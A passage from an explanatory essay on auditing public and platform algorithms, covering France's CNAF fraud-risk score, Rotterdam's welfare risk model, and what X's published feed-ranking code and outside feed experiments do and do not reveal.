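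CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains the new score, which is meant to predict overpayments of at least €600 that have lasted six months or more. The fund fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 files that it had chosen at random and checked, and it found such an overpayment in 18% of them. The score uses a formula with 17 variables for months before the fund began filling in claimants' income declarations for them, and one with 11 variables for the months since.

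For each variable, the note gives an odds ratio, the number by which that variable multiplies the odds of such an overpayment. Under the 17-variable formula, a single worker who earns slightly less than the minimum wage (1.1), gets more than €250 a month in in-work benefit (2.7) and receives between €200 and €1,400 in total benefits (1.5) has odds about 4.5 times the reference level (1.1 × 2.7 × 1.5). A couple who both work (0.8), have an income of at least twice the minimum wage (0.5) and receive less than €200 in benefits has odds 0.4 times that level. If nothing else differs, the single worker's odds are about 11 times the couple's.

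This table is closer than the programs to the plain explanation that the EU's Court of Justice demanded in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But the programs contain details that the note leaves out. For instance, La Quadrature found from the code that a variable about children's activities covers only children over 16.

The label of one published variable is easy to misread. The variable concerns child maintenance payments, but it multiplies a household's odds by 1.9 whether the household reported some or none on a quarterly income declaration. Only the 45% of households to which the question did not apply avoid the increase. Claimants file these declarations for RSA and the in-work benefit, so the variable is probably mainly a marker for claiming either one. La Quadrature's brief treats it as discrimination based on both family situation and poverty, but the claim about poverty looks much stronger.

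Neither formula contains the claimant's sex or nationality. The fund says it removed both before fitting the model, along with addresses, previous checks and most behavioural data, such as how often claimants log in. Someone who audited only the published programs could truthfully report that they contain no rule about women or foreigners.

The fund's own statisticians had already compared the 5% of households with the highest scores with all claimants in October 2025, using data on everyone who claimed in 2024. According to La Quadrature's brief, both the old score and the new one over-represented single parents, especially single women, in the top 5%, along with households in which the claimant or their partner came from outside the EU. The coefficients can help explain this result, since these groups may more often have low or irregular incomes, but nobody could have calculated it from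 the coefficients alone.

A statement from the coalition, Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), says that in this study the fund recognised the score's discriminatory effects, but in court the fund disputes that the study is reliable or significant. One possible weakness is that the fund checks far fewer than 5% of households on the basis of their scores. It made about 254,000 such checks in 2021, equivalent to 1.9% of households, and 166,000 in 2024. La Quadrature replies that a group over-represented in the top 5% is very likely to remain over-represented among the households that inspectors visit or question.

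That is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. Inspectors also use other information and plan home visits to reduce travel, so they sometimes depart from the list. According to minutes of the fund's ethics committee, though, they check nearly all files in the top 1%. The fund says a full evaluation needs data from real use. It plans to measure which groups its inspectors check, and those figures would settle this part of the dispute.

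They would not settle whether the score is lawful. The fund says it cannot avoid using income, because most of the benefits at risk of overpayment depend on it. It adds that households with no income would face more checks if inspectors chose files at random or targeted the largest payments. La Quadrature answers that using a household's poverty to calculate its benefits differs from using it to decide whom to investigate. The Conseil d'État had not ruled when the group filed its brief on 30 January 2026.

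### What each disclosure added in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home, looked through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a newsroom that investigated the model with WIRED, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam gave it more information than any other agency did.

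The city first sent Braun, Constantaras and colleagues the source code used to train the model, a list of the model's variables ranked by importance, and the city's own evaluations. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* reports that these materials showed the model took 315 inputs. About 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions of claimants, including comments on their appearance. The evaluations showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

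The code also included a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth of scores. Someone who had only the code might have credited Rotterdam with running this test. When the journalists asked, the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

The model's learned rules were stored outside the training code, in 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a claimant's data, such as whether the person was female, and produced a number. The model combined the 500 numbers into a score. The ranked list showed that age mattered most, nearly three times as much as the next variable. The ranking measures how heavily the model relied on each variable, but not whether being young raised or lowered the score.

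Over the following year the city also handed over the trained model, a file that anyone with the right software could run. The journalists could now invent a claimant, get a score, change one answer and see how the score changed. Because the trees combine variables, the same change can affect two people very differently, so testing a few invented claimants would not have reliably shown how the model scored people across the city.

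Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The web page that displayed the charts also contained real rows of the data, without names or postcodes. The city later said this should not have happened. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) took the episode as a sign of how rarely governments disclose this much.

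With the data, Braun and colleagues could compare the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, to see who gets high scores. They could also make two copies of the whole dataset, change everyone to a parent in one and to childless in the other, and score both to see how much of the difference between the groups is caused by parenthood itself.

Parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Language had a larger effect on its own, with the same people 2.2 times as likely to get a high score if their Dutch was poor rather than good. Changing several characteristics at once had the greatest effect. Making everyone a migrant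 mother made a high score more than five times as likely as making everyone a single Dutch man.

Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded sex produced a gap of nearly 0.02. Other differences between men and women in the data therefore offset about half of the model's penalty for being female.

The training data also had a weakness that inspecting the code or the trained model could not have revealed. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Yet the model relied on age more than on any other variable, and gave young people higher scores.

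The journalists never got the record of which people in the data had broken the rules. They could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about those groups more often. About half of the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with 21% in the city's random checks, so their exact figures would also have been different for Rotterdam's claimants as a whole. The city nevertheless accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's set of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

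van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that none of this testing was needed to see the problem coming. In their view, anyone who had examined the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its biases before the city used it. For language they are surely right, since twenty variables about how well people speak Dutch are an obvious stand-in for migrant background. The list of variables would have been a good enough reason to stop and test the model. It would not have told anyone that parenthood itself had a small effect, or that other differences partly hid the penalty for women.

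### How much data an auditor needs

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to try to find out how much data a city would have to release on purpose, rather than by accident as Rotterdam did. They trained one model to predict which people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They measured how differently each model treated Black and white people, then repeated the audit with worse data to see whether an auditor would still reach the right conclusion.

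Small samples could badly mislead an auditor. In one test, the parole model disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points. But in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead. Leaving out one important variable before running the model could also hide a large disparity. Auditors usually don't know the full list of variables, so they might not notice that one was missing. That is a good reason to disclose at least the list, even when the code stays secret.

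An auditor who cannot run the model may try to rebuild it from a description and a dataset. Zaccour and colleagues found that this can work, but in the parole case it took roughly 160% more data to get reliable results. They give La Quadrature's French audit as an example of this weak access, but La Quadrature had the coefficients, so it didn't need to rebuild the model, and it lacked data about real claimants.

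Agencies worried about privacy sometimes offer synthetic data, which software generates to resemble the real records. Zaccour and colleagues tested four ways of making it, and all four understated the disparities. One made both models look fair however biased they were. Braun and colleagues had earlier made a synthetic copy of the Rotterdam training data as a cross-check. In that copy, men were slightly more likely than women to get a high score, the reverse of the result from the real records.

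Simple tables of the model's right and wrong predictions for each group did much better. An agency can count these predictions, add a little random noise to protect individuals, and publish the totals. In samples of more than 5,000 people, the tables gave accurate measures of disparity even under strict privacy settings. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of this kind, without the noise, to examine how a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits had treated men and women. It had no code and could not run the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

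Zaccour and colleagues warn that such tables let auditors measure only the groups the agency has chosen to count, and do little to explain a disparity. They still seem the obvious thing for the French fund to add to its published programs. Because the fund covers 13.8 million households, it could report each year how many households its inspectors checked in each group, and how often they found an overpayment, with very little risk to anyone's privacy.

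## What X's published feed code shows and leaves out

The social network X released its feed code voluntarily, unlike the welfare agencies, which gave up theirs slowly and mostly because somebody had demanded it. On 31 March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from other accounts. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, promised that any interested person could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X has since published much more, including its ranking weights, but outsiders still can't predict a real person's feed with that accuracy.

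### How the feed ranks posts

Twitter described the original system in a blog post. Users were publishing about 500 million tweets a day, and the system picked out a handful each time someone opened the app. It first collected around 1,500 candidate tweets, on average half from accounts the person followed and half from strangers whose tweets seemed to match the person's interests. For each candidate, a neural network with about 48 million learned parameters then estimated the probability of each of ten reactions, such as the person liking it or replying to it. The system combined the ten probabilities into a single score, sorted the tweets by score, applied filters and adjustments to keep the feed varied, and mixed in advertisements. This process ran about five billion times a day, and each run took under 1.5 seconds on average.

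The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company has given that reaction. X has since replaced most of the surrounding program but kept this formula.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 2% and 1.5%. A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. B scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.015 = 0.2125, so B comes first. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. With that weight, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.085, and A comes first. (The two posts tie at a reply weight of 8.)

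In 2023 Twitter stored the weights outside the program because engineers adjusted them often, so it had to publish them separately. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed this out in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote.

Narayanan still thought the weights were the most important part of the release, because no major platform had published its formula before. They showed that Twitter penalised posts heavily if it expected the viewer to click "not interested", so people could improve their feeds by using that button. The formula ignored whether a viewer would linger over a post, and Narayanan approved because people linger over plenty of things they would never recommend. By January 2026, lingering was on X's list of predicted reactions.

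### What Twitter withheld in 2023

Twitter published code for training its ranking model but not the trained model or the data, which would have exposed users' private activity. It suggested that outsiders train the model on simulated data. An engineer might learn from this how to build a recommender, but not why a particular tweet reached a particular person. Narayanan said that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If so, the published code reveals less about how the system behaves than the withheld data would.

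The release also lacked the advertising code and most of the code for detecting tweets that break the rules. The guide *awesome twitter algo*, which maps the repository, lists the configuration and build tools as missing too. According to Social Media Today, Twitter said it had excluded anything that would compromise users' safety and privacy or help bad actors. That is a fair reason to keep a spam filter secret, but platforms also increasingly demote borderline posts they might once have deleted, and they do it without telling anyone. Without the detection code, people who suspected that Twitter was secretly hiding their tweets learned very little about whether it was.

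Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the published files were fake but doubted that they were much of an advance. Twitter had just raised the price of data access to about $500,000 a year, so outside researchers had lost the most practical way to compare the code with what people actually saw.

### Paying accounts and the label for Elon Musk

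The clearest discovery of 2023 was that the code boosted tweets from subscribers to Twitter Blue, a paid service that came with a blue checkmark. The code multiplied the tweets' scores by 4 for viewers who followed the subscriber and by 2 for other viewers. On its subscription page, Twitter advertised priority for replies but did not mention a boost for ordinary tweets. Messing relayed a suggestion that US consumer regulators might consider the boost paid promotion and require Twitter to label the tweets as advertisements.

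Narayanan stressed that a score four times as high does not mean an audience four times as large. Under the 2023 weights, a subscriber's tweet that would score 0.05 without the boost scores 0.20 with it. In a feed with posts A and B, this moves the tweet from third place to second, above A but below B. If A and B also came from subscribers whom the viewer follows, the boost would leave the order unchanged. But a tweet that more people see early on may collect reactions that raise its later engagement predictions, and the effect could then be more than fourfold. The code proved that Twitter had deliberately favoured paying accounts, but only an experiment on real feeds could have measured how much they gained.

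Readers also found a label called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". The labels attracted far more ridicule than the boost, but they did not change any tweet's score. Messing traced them to an internal platform that Twitter had used, at least in the past, to decide whether to launch new features. They let engineers see how a proposed change affected Musk's tweets or those of prominent politicians in each party. Twitter removed the code the next day and called it "stats collection code" in a note, but anyone can still read the deleted lines in the repository's history.

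A label used only for measurement can still affect the feed. Suppose engineers test a misinformation filter, and it reduces the reach of Republican accounts more than that of Democratic ones because the Republican accounts share more misinformation. If the company refuses to launch anything that treats the two groups unequally, the measurement keeps the filter out of the feed. Messing raised this possibility, and thought the Musk label was consistent with reports that engineers worried about how each change would affect him. The code doesn't record why anyone approved or rejected a launch, so readers can't use it to check either point.

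The labels themselves are not a boost for Musk's posts, although the press reported that Twitter had also built one, and engineers would have wanted labels like these to monitor it. Messing's reading is therefore better supported than some later accounts, which make stronger claims about the labels. For example, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at that German media institute, says that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts.

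Other readers found real lines of code but misunderstood which part of the system used them. A claim that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine was based on code for Spaces, its live audio product. Several accounts said they had found the ranking weights, but they had found settings for a search tool that helps collect candidate tweets and doesn't rank the final feed.

### Tracing the 2025 code backwards

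Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. X made a small update to the repository that July and no other substantive one until September 2025, when a single change added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. The change included a new service for collecting posts from accounts a user does not follow and the code connecting the feed to Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, but not the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok or the weights in use. X also left out the top-level files needed to build the whole program, so outsiders could not build and run it the way Matthews and colleagues had with New York's DNA software.

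This version, which Bekavac and Mayer audited in a November 2026 paper, has about 615,000 lines across dozens of services. They judged that reading all of it was unrealistic, and that even a complete reading would miss most of what determines the feed, because so many of the important values are not in the code.

They worked in the opposite direction, with a method they call a backwards walk. They listed the features that X had publicly described as live or new, then opened the code that assembles the finished feed and followed its connections back to each feature. They set aside any component that the feed's code never called. For the remaining components, they traced every input to its origin in the repository, or recorded a dead end where the input came from outside it. The same approach might have led an inspector to Volkswagen's code for detecting emissions tests.

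Bekavac and Mayer also sorted the components into four classes according to how much a reader can learn about them.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example in X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | A factor that lowers strangers' posts, set to 0.75 unless X overrides it |
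| III: interface only | A call to an outside component and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's verdict that a post is spam |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

To show how the classes combine, they followed an imaginary reply by a paying user through the system as it was scored for somebody who doesn't follow that user. The system can find the reply through about 35 sources, but which of them are on depends on configuration. The code contains the 48-hour age limit in full. Outside services supply the author's badge and Grok's labels. A ranking model on X's own servers, called Navi, predicts 15 reactions, and the predictions are combined using weights from outside the code. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score, unless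 X has changed either factor. If X has switched them on, the last filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. A reader of the code could therefore be sure about the age limit, but not about whether this reply would rank above any other post.

### Thirteen dead ends and some dead code

The audit found 13 places where the feed's code depends on something X did not publish. The missing parts include both ranking models (Navi and a newer one called Phoenix), the switches that turn whole components on or off, and the production values of 30 ranking weights. Those weights are all set to zero in the published files, so the program as published would give every post the same score. A reader can see that X predicts whether someone will like, reply to or screenshot a post, but not which of these predictions raise the post's score.

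Several other gaps involve Grok, which attaches 13 annotations to each post when that part of the system is on. One records whether a post is "low quality" and another gives it a "slop" score, but the release defines neither term. A label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer illustrate this with files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a "safety blocklist" of websites included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Volkswagen's "acoustic condition", which was used to detect emissions tests, is an even better example.

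Feeds favour new material, but X's 2025 code has extra routes for finding "evergreen" posts, which are older or longer-lasting. One of these routes finds posts across national borders. A person or system at X decides which posts qualify, but the published code contains neither the list of posts nor the selection criteria. All these routes are off by default and named as experiments, so they may never have affected anyone's feed. If X did turn them on, it gave selected posts extra distribution by a standard that nobody outside the company could examine.

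Bekavac and Mayer also found that X had left three old versions of the feed's assembly code in the repository, though nothing calls them any more. These files refer to 36 parameters that the July 2023 version defines but the 2025 code does not, so the researchers could easily have mistaken them for dead ends. The parameters include 17 weights for the old ranking model, filters against "competitor" accounts and web addresses, and a rule that let verified authors reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from somebody the viewer followed.

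An auditor who searched the 2025 files for "verified" would have found that last rule and could have reported a privilege that the feed no longer granted. Checking whether suspicious code is still reachable is therefore as important as finding it, at least when a company publishes updates on top of old material. However, this check relies on the connections in the published files, and X may connect the code differently on its own servers.

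### From a visible boost to a model input

The same audit traces the boosts for paying accounts. The multipliers of 4 and 2 appeared in the March 2023 release. In July 2023, X's code also raised the scores of creators who could sell subscriptions, by 10% for followers and 30% for non-followers. By September 2025, the code that runs the feed no longer contained any of these boosts, but X now told the ranking model whether an author had a blue checkmark. The code doesn't show whether the model learned to raise paying accounts' scores, lower them or ignore the checkmark.

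This made the system harder to inspect. A reader of the 2023 code could point to the number 4 as the preference for accounts with a badge, but by 2025 they would have had to run a large set of posts through the model, each with and without a badge, and compare the scores. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that researchers ask X for the results of such a test under the EU's Digital Services Act. They did find one explicit preference that still ran, in a service that X's push notifications call. By default, the service puts posts from paying accounts first, although that setting too might be different in production.

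The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the checkmark looked like proof of identity but anyone could buy it. The decision did not cover ranking, so the evidence in the code raises a separate question about how buying a checkmark affected the ranking of a user's posts.

Grok's most sensitive annotation labels a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, scoring rule or model input in the release uses the label, which is good evidence that the comment is true of the published code.

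The label has other uses that users might object to. The system can count how many left, right and neutral posts it has served to a viewer and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on. Anyone with access to such a log could learn a good deal about the political content each user reads. EU law restricts the processing of data that reveals political opinions and bans advertising based on profiles built from it. An auditor would need to know which other programs read the logs, but those programs are not in the repository. Reading the code therefore largely answered the most likely accusation, that X used this label to rank posts by their politics, but it also raised a privacy question that no test of the feed's outputs would have suggested.

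### The rewritten system of January and May 2026

The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited was already out of date when their paper appeared. PPC Land (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within a week and again every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. X published a separate, rewritten repository ten days later. Bekavac and Mayer excluded it from their audit because they had begun their work before it existed and X's help pages still referred to the old repository.

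In the accompanying description, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A feature is a fact about a post or user that engineers chose to give the model, and earlier versions used thousands. Phoenix, now the main ranking model, is the same kind of neural network as Grok. It uses what a person has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will react to each new post. X published the code for this pipeline and a list of 15 predicted reactions, from likes to reports, but not the weight given to each reaction or the trained model.

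The new code was much easier to read than the old but in one respect less informative. Engineers who want to favour long conversations may write a rule that a reader can find, whereas a model that learns the same preference from users' behaviour stores it across millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to write a political slant into the algorithm, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is a plausible account of how such a model could go wrong, but the published code can't confirm it, and Wiedemann's statement includes no measurements. Musk's staff still chose which reactions to predict and how much each one counts, and readers can inspect those choices whenever X publishes them.

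The next dated notes in X's description are from 15 May, almost four months later rather than four weeks. X (2026) added code for placing advertisements and classifying posts, including detecting spam. It also added a small trained version of Phoenix, a file of about 3 gigabytes, so that people could run the process from finding posts to ranking them. The description gave the scoring formula but not the values of its weights, which X published in August.

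The small model is useful for seeing how the parts fit together. X designed Phoenix so that a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the same batch. A researcher can therefore alter one thing about a post and attribute any change in its score to that alteration. But the result would apply only to the small model, which has two layers and its own learned parameters. X's live model could react differently to the same alteration.

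### The weights and filters of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 X released much more code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that the codebase became 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, said that people would be "fairly shocked that we are releasing" some of it. The release included the weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the code that X uses to train and run the full version of Phoenix, with synthetic data for trying it out.

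Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, and a reply, a quotation or a private message 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, the highest of the familiar actions. The penalties were much larger, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights in X's code, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Some readers found the correct weights but assumed they multiplied counts, and immediately concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). X added an explanation the next day. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a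 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the first adds 0.025 to the score and the second subtracts 0.0117. According to X's comments, a report also counts only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link and reports the post together should have little effect.

Several hand-written rules then adjust the score, despite the January description of a system with hardly any. An author's second post in a feed keeps half its score, and later ones keep less, but never below a quarter. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. If the viewer in the earlier example follows post B's author but not post A's, A's score under the August weights drops from 0.10 to 0.075, putting it behind B's 0.085 again. Another rule helps new authors by lifting some posts with few views to around 15th or 16th place. The code includes limits of 1,000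 followers and 24 hours for this rule, parts of which vary between experimental groups.

The filters mattered at least as much to people who believed that X was hiding their posts. X still shows posts with some safety labels, including certain ones for spam and adult content, to the author's followers but not to other users. The author still sees the post and gets the usual replies from regular readers. From outside X, the restriction looks the same as a lack of interest from new readers. The code shows that X can limit posts in this way, but not whether it has done so to any given author.

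X began testing a tool called Under the Hood to address that problem. It lets some users download a summary of the labels that X has applied to their account and posts in the past month. This file is probably more useful to an individual worried author than the entire codebase, because it records what the live system did. However, the file comes from X, so an author who distrusts the company still has to rely on it for an accurate summary.

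Li and Gao used the published algorithm to study what would happen if X changed it. They rebuilt the 2023 version, fitted a simulation to posts about the 2024 US election, and compared how far tweets linking to credible and less credible websites spread. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of the less credible sources and sometimes increased it. The advantage shrank when they changed the formula so that a tweet gained full amplification only if it was predicted to get enough replies and quotations.

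Their explanation is that a sum lets one kind of reaction make up for the absence of another. In their data, replies made up 33% of the reactions to an average tweet from a less credible source, and 46% for a tweet from a more credible source with the same total. Under the 2023 formula, the less credible tweet can compensate with likes and retweets. The argument assumes that replies and quotations are signs of careful thought, which seems too generous for X. The results also come from simulated users, not from observations of X's feed. But they do suggest that people who focused on individual weights in 2023 and 2026 overlooked a more important line of code, the one that adds the weighted reactions together.

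### What the August release did not settle

The August release removed several of the obstacles that Bekavac and Mayer had recorded in the 2025 code. It included the production weights they had identified as missing, which moved that part of the system from class II to class I. It also included working code for Phoenix and code for SimClusters, which groups users into communities with similar interests. Many of the safety filters became readable. The status of the evergreen lists is less clear, because the rewritten system may not use them.

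X has published the design of Phoenix but not the live version's learned parameters, which are the most important omission. X also left out the prompts Grok uses to label posts and blanked out several of the severity cutoffs. Even with the prompts, an auditor could not reproduce every label, because a language model may label the same post differently the next time. X creates each label once and stores it, so an auditor investigating why a post vanished would need the stored label as well as the program that produced it.

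X has published updates often since August, and the weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, describes a release from early December with 15,000 new lines. Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Only the weights' relative sizes affect the order of posts, so the penalty has in effect weakened slightly, from 86 times the weight of a like to 79, even though its raw value grew.

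Frequent updates make it more plausible that the repository resembles the running system, but they don't prove it. On 15 July 2026, Musk promised that X would open its entire codebase after a security review and would invite outsiders to check that the published code matched what the company ran, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered only the feed, and it is unclear whether anyone has carried out the promised check.

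In December, Mick could not tell from X's public code whether a new label affected how posts were ranked. X had begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and its description says that such posts get no credit for the replies they are expected to attract. The public code looks up the label for up to 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed, but it omits the final switch that decides whether the label changes the ranking. Mick suspects the switch is on, because X would otherwise have little reason to look up the labels.

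## What experiments on X found that its code did not show

Someone who can't tell from X's code whether a switch is on can still observe what the feed shows. This is easier on X than on most platforms because X has long offered a second feed, Following, beside For You. In the years when researchers studied it, Following showed only posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. Researchers could therefore collect both feeds for the same person at the same moment and measure the difference.

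### Angrier and more hostile posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made this comparison between 11 and 27 February 2023, about a month before Twitter published its code. They recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their algorithmic feed and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, and participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

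The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about the opposing side (0.17 SD). Participants liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

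Someone reading the code that Twitter published the next month could have guessed part of this, because the formula strongly favoured replies over likes and angry posts attract arguments. But the formula also penalised posts that people marked "not interested", which could have the opposite effect, and the code doesn't show how often people reply in anger or press that button. Even Milli and colleagues, who knew the research on engagement ranking well, got one of their five predictions wrong. They expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious because it was designed to bring them back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

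The team also tested a rule that Twitter did not use, which ranked tweets by whether the reader had said they wanted to see tweets like those. The top ten tweets under this rule were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This side effect would have been hard to foresee without data, even though asking people what they want seems an obvious fix to anyone who has read the formula.

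Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar pattern without human participants. They ran 1,120 X accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, whose ages, home towns, education and political outlooks came from census and survey data. Every day, each account spent four sessions of about ten minutes on each feed. The model chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

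The accounts saw posts more than 200,000 times in total. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in For You than in Following, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 69.7%. Polarising posts, which set groups against each other in moral terms, were 32.3% more common (23.7% to 41.6%). Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed, so a 39.2% relative increase brings them to about 5.4%. The same calculation takes polarising posts from 14.0% to about 18.5%.

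The average does not show the large difference between users. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80.3% more common in For You, while for right-leaning personas there was no significant difference. Nobody would have expected this from reading the 2023 formula, because it treats everyone's predicted replies alike. No substantially newer code was available in November 2024.

The experiment couldn't identify the responsible component either. Morosini and colleagues point out that For You includes posts from strangers, which Following leaves out, so their figures don't isolate the effect of ranking. If half of the For You feed came from strangers and 6.9% of strangers' posts were toxic, the overall figure would reach 5.4% even with the posts in random order.

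### Conservative posts and political opinions

Neither study could show whether reading such a feed for weeks changes people's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this between July and September 2023, a few months after the first code release. They randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 users who completed the experiment, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

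Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

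Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Reading the ranking code would not reveal this effect, because part of the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people chose to follow, even after they leave the algorithmic feed. However, people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

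A smaller group ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3.1% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more likely to appear there, while posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely. For the automated accounts of November 2024, right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common in For You than in Following, with no significant increase for left-leaning posts. The two sets of results came from quite different methods, used more than a year apart, and both showed a slant towards conservative posts.

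Twitter's formula has no term for an author's politics or profession. Someone who searched the release for a political rule could have correctly reported that the labels for Democrats and Republicans did not affect ranking, but would have missed the slant. The code contained one possible cause, the boost for paying accounts. If conservative activists bought the blue checkmark more often than other authors, the boost would have lifted their posts. But the experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't separate the effect of the boost from the effects of the ranking model's predictions or the way the system picks strangers' posts.

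The slant is also weak evidence of what Elon Musk intended, because Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company, according to an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

In September and October 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared people's X feeds with what they said they cared about (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the 715 participants were active American users, chosen to match national proportions by ethnicity, gender and party. They completed a standard survey of 19 basic values, and a browser extension collected both of each participant's feeds. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values.

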